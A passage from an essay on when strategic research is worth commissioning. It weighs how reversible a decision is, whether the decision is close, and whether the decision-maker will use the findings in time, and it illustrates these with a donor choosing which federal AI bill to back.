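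The value of studying first also depends on whether people can reverse the decision. If they could undo half the harm of a backfire, so that the loss was 4 instead of 8, acting at once would be worth 4.4 at a 40% chance of a backfire. The study would then add nothing, and it would be better to try the action and watch what happens. A training programme can change its curriculum after a bad year, but researchers can't take back a published method, and it is very hard to close a lab that has investors and thousands of staff. Decisions that are this hard to reverse deserve study even when they look fairly safe.

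The decision a study informs should also be close. People often want research most when they already feel sure something is a mistake, because a report would help them win the argument. Such a report may help persuade others, but its sponsors will learn little from it. Before commissioning a study, sponsors should ask which result would change their decision and how likely that result is. If nobody can name one, they should spend the money on something else.

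Finally, strategic research helps only if the person making the decision is willing to listen and the findings arrive in time. A donor deciding in December 2026 which version of a federal AI bill to support is a good candidate for it. The law could shape the whole industry and be hard to amend, informed people disagree about whether national rules should override state ones, and the donor owns no shares in an AI lab, so has no such financial reason to ignore the findings. But the new Congress meets in January, so the donor needs a few weeks of research on how each version would change what companies do, and should probably decide without waiting for more.
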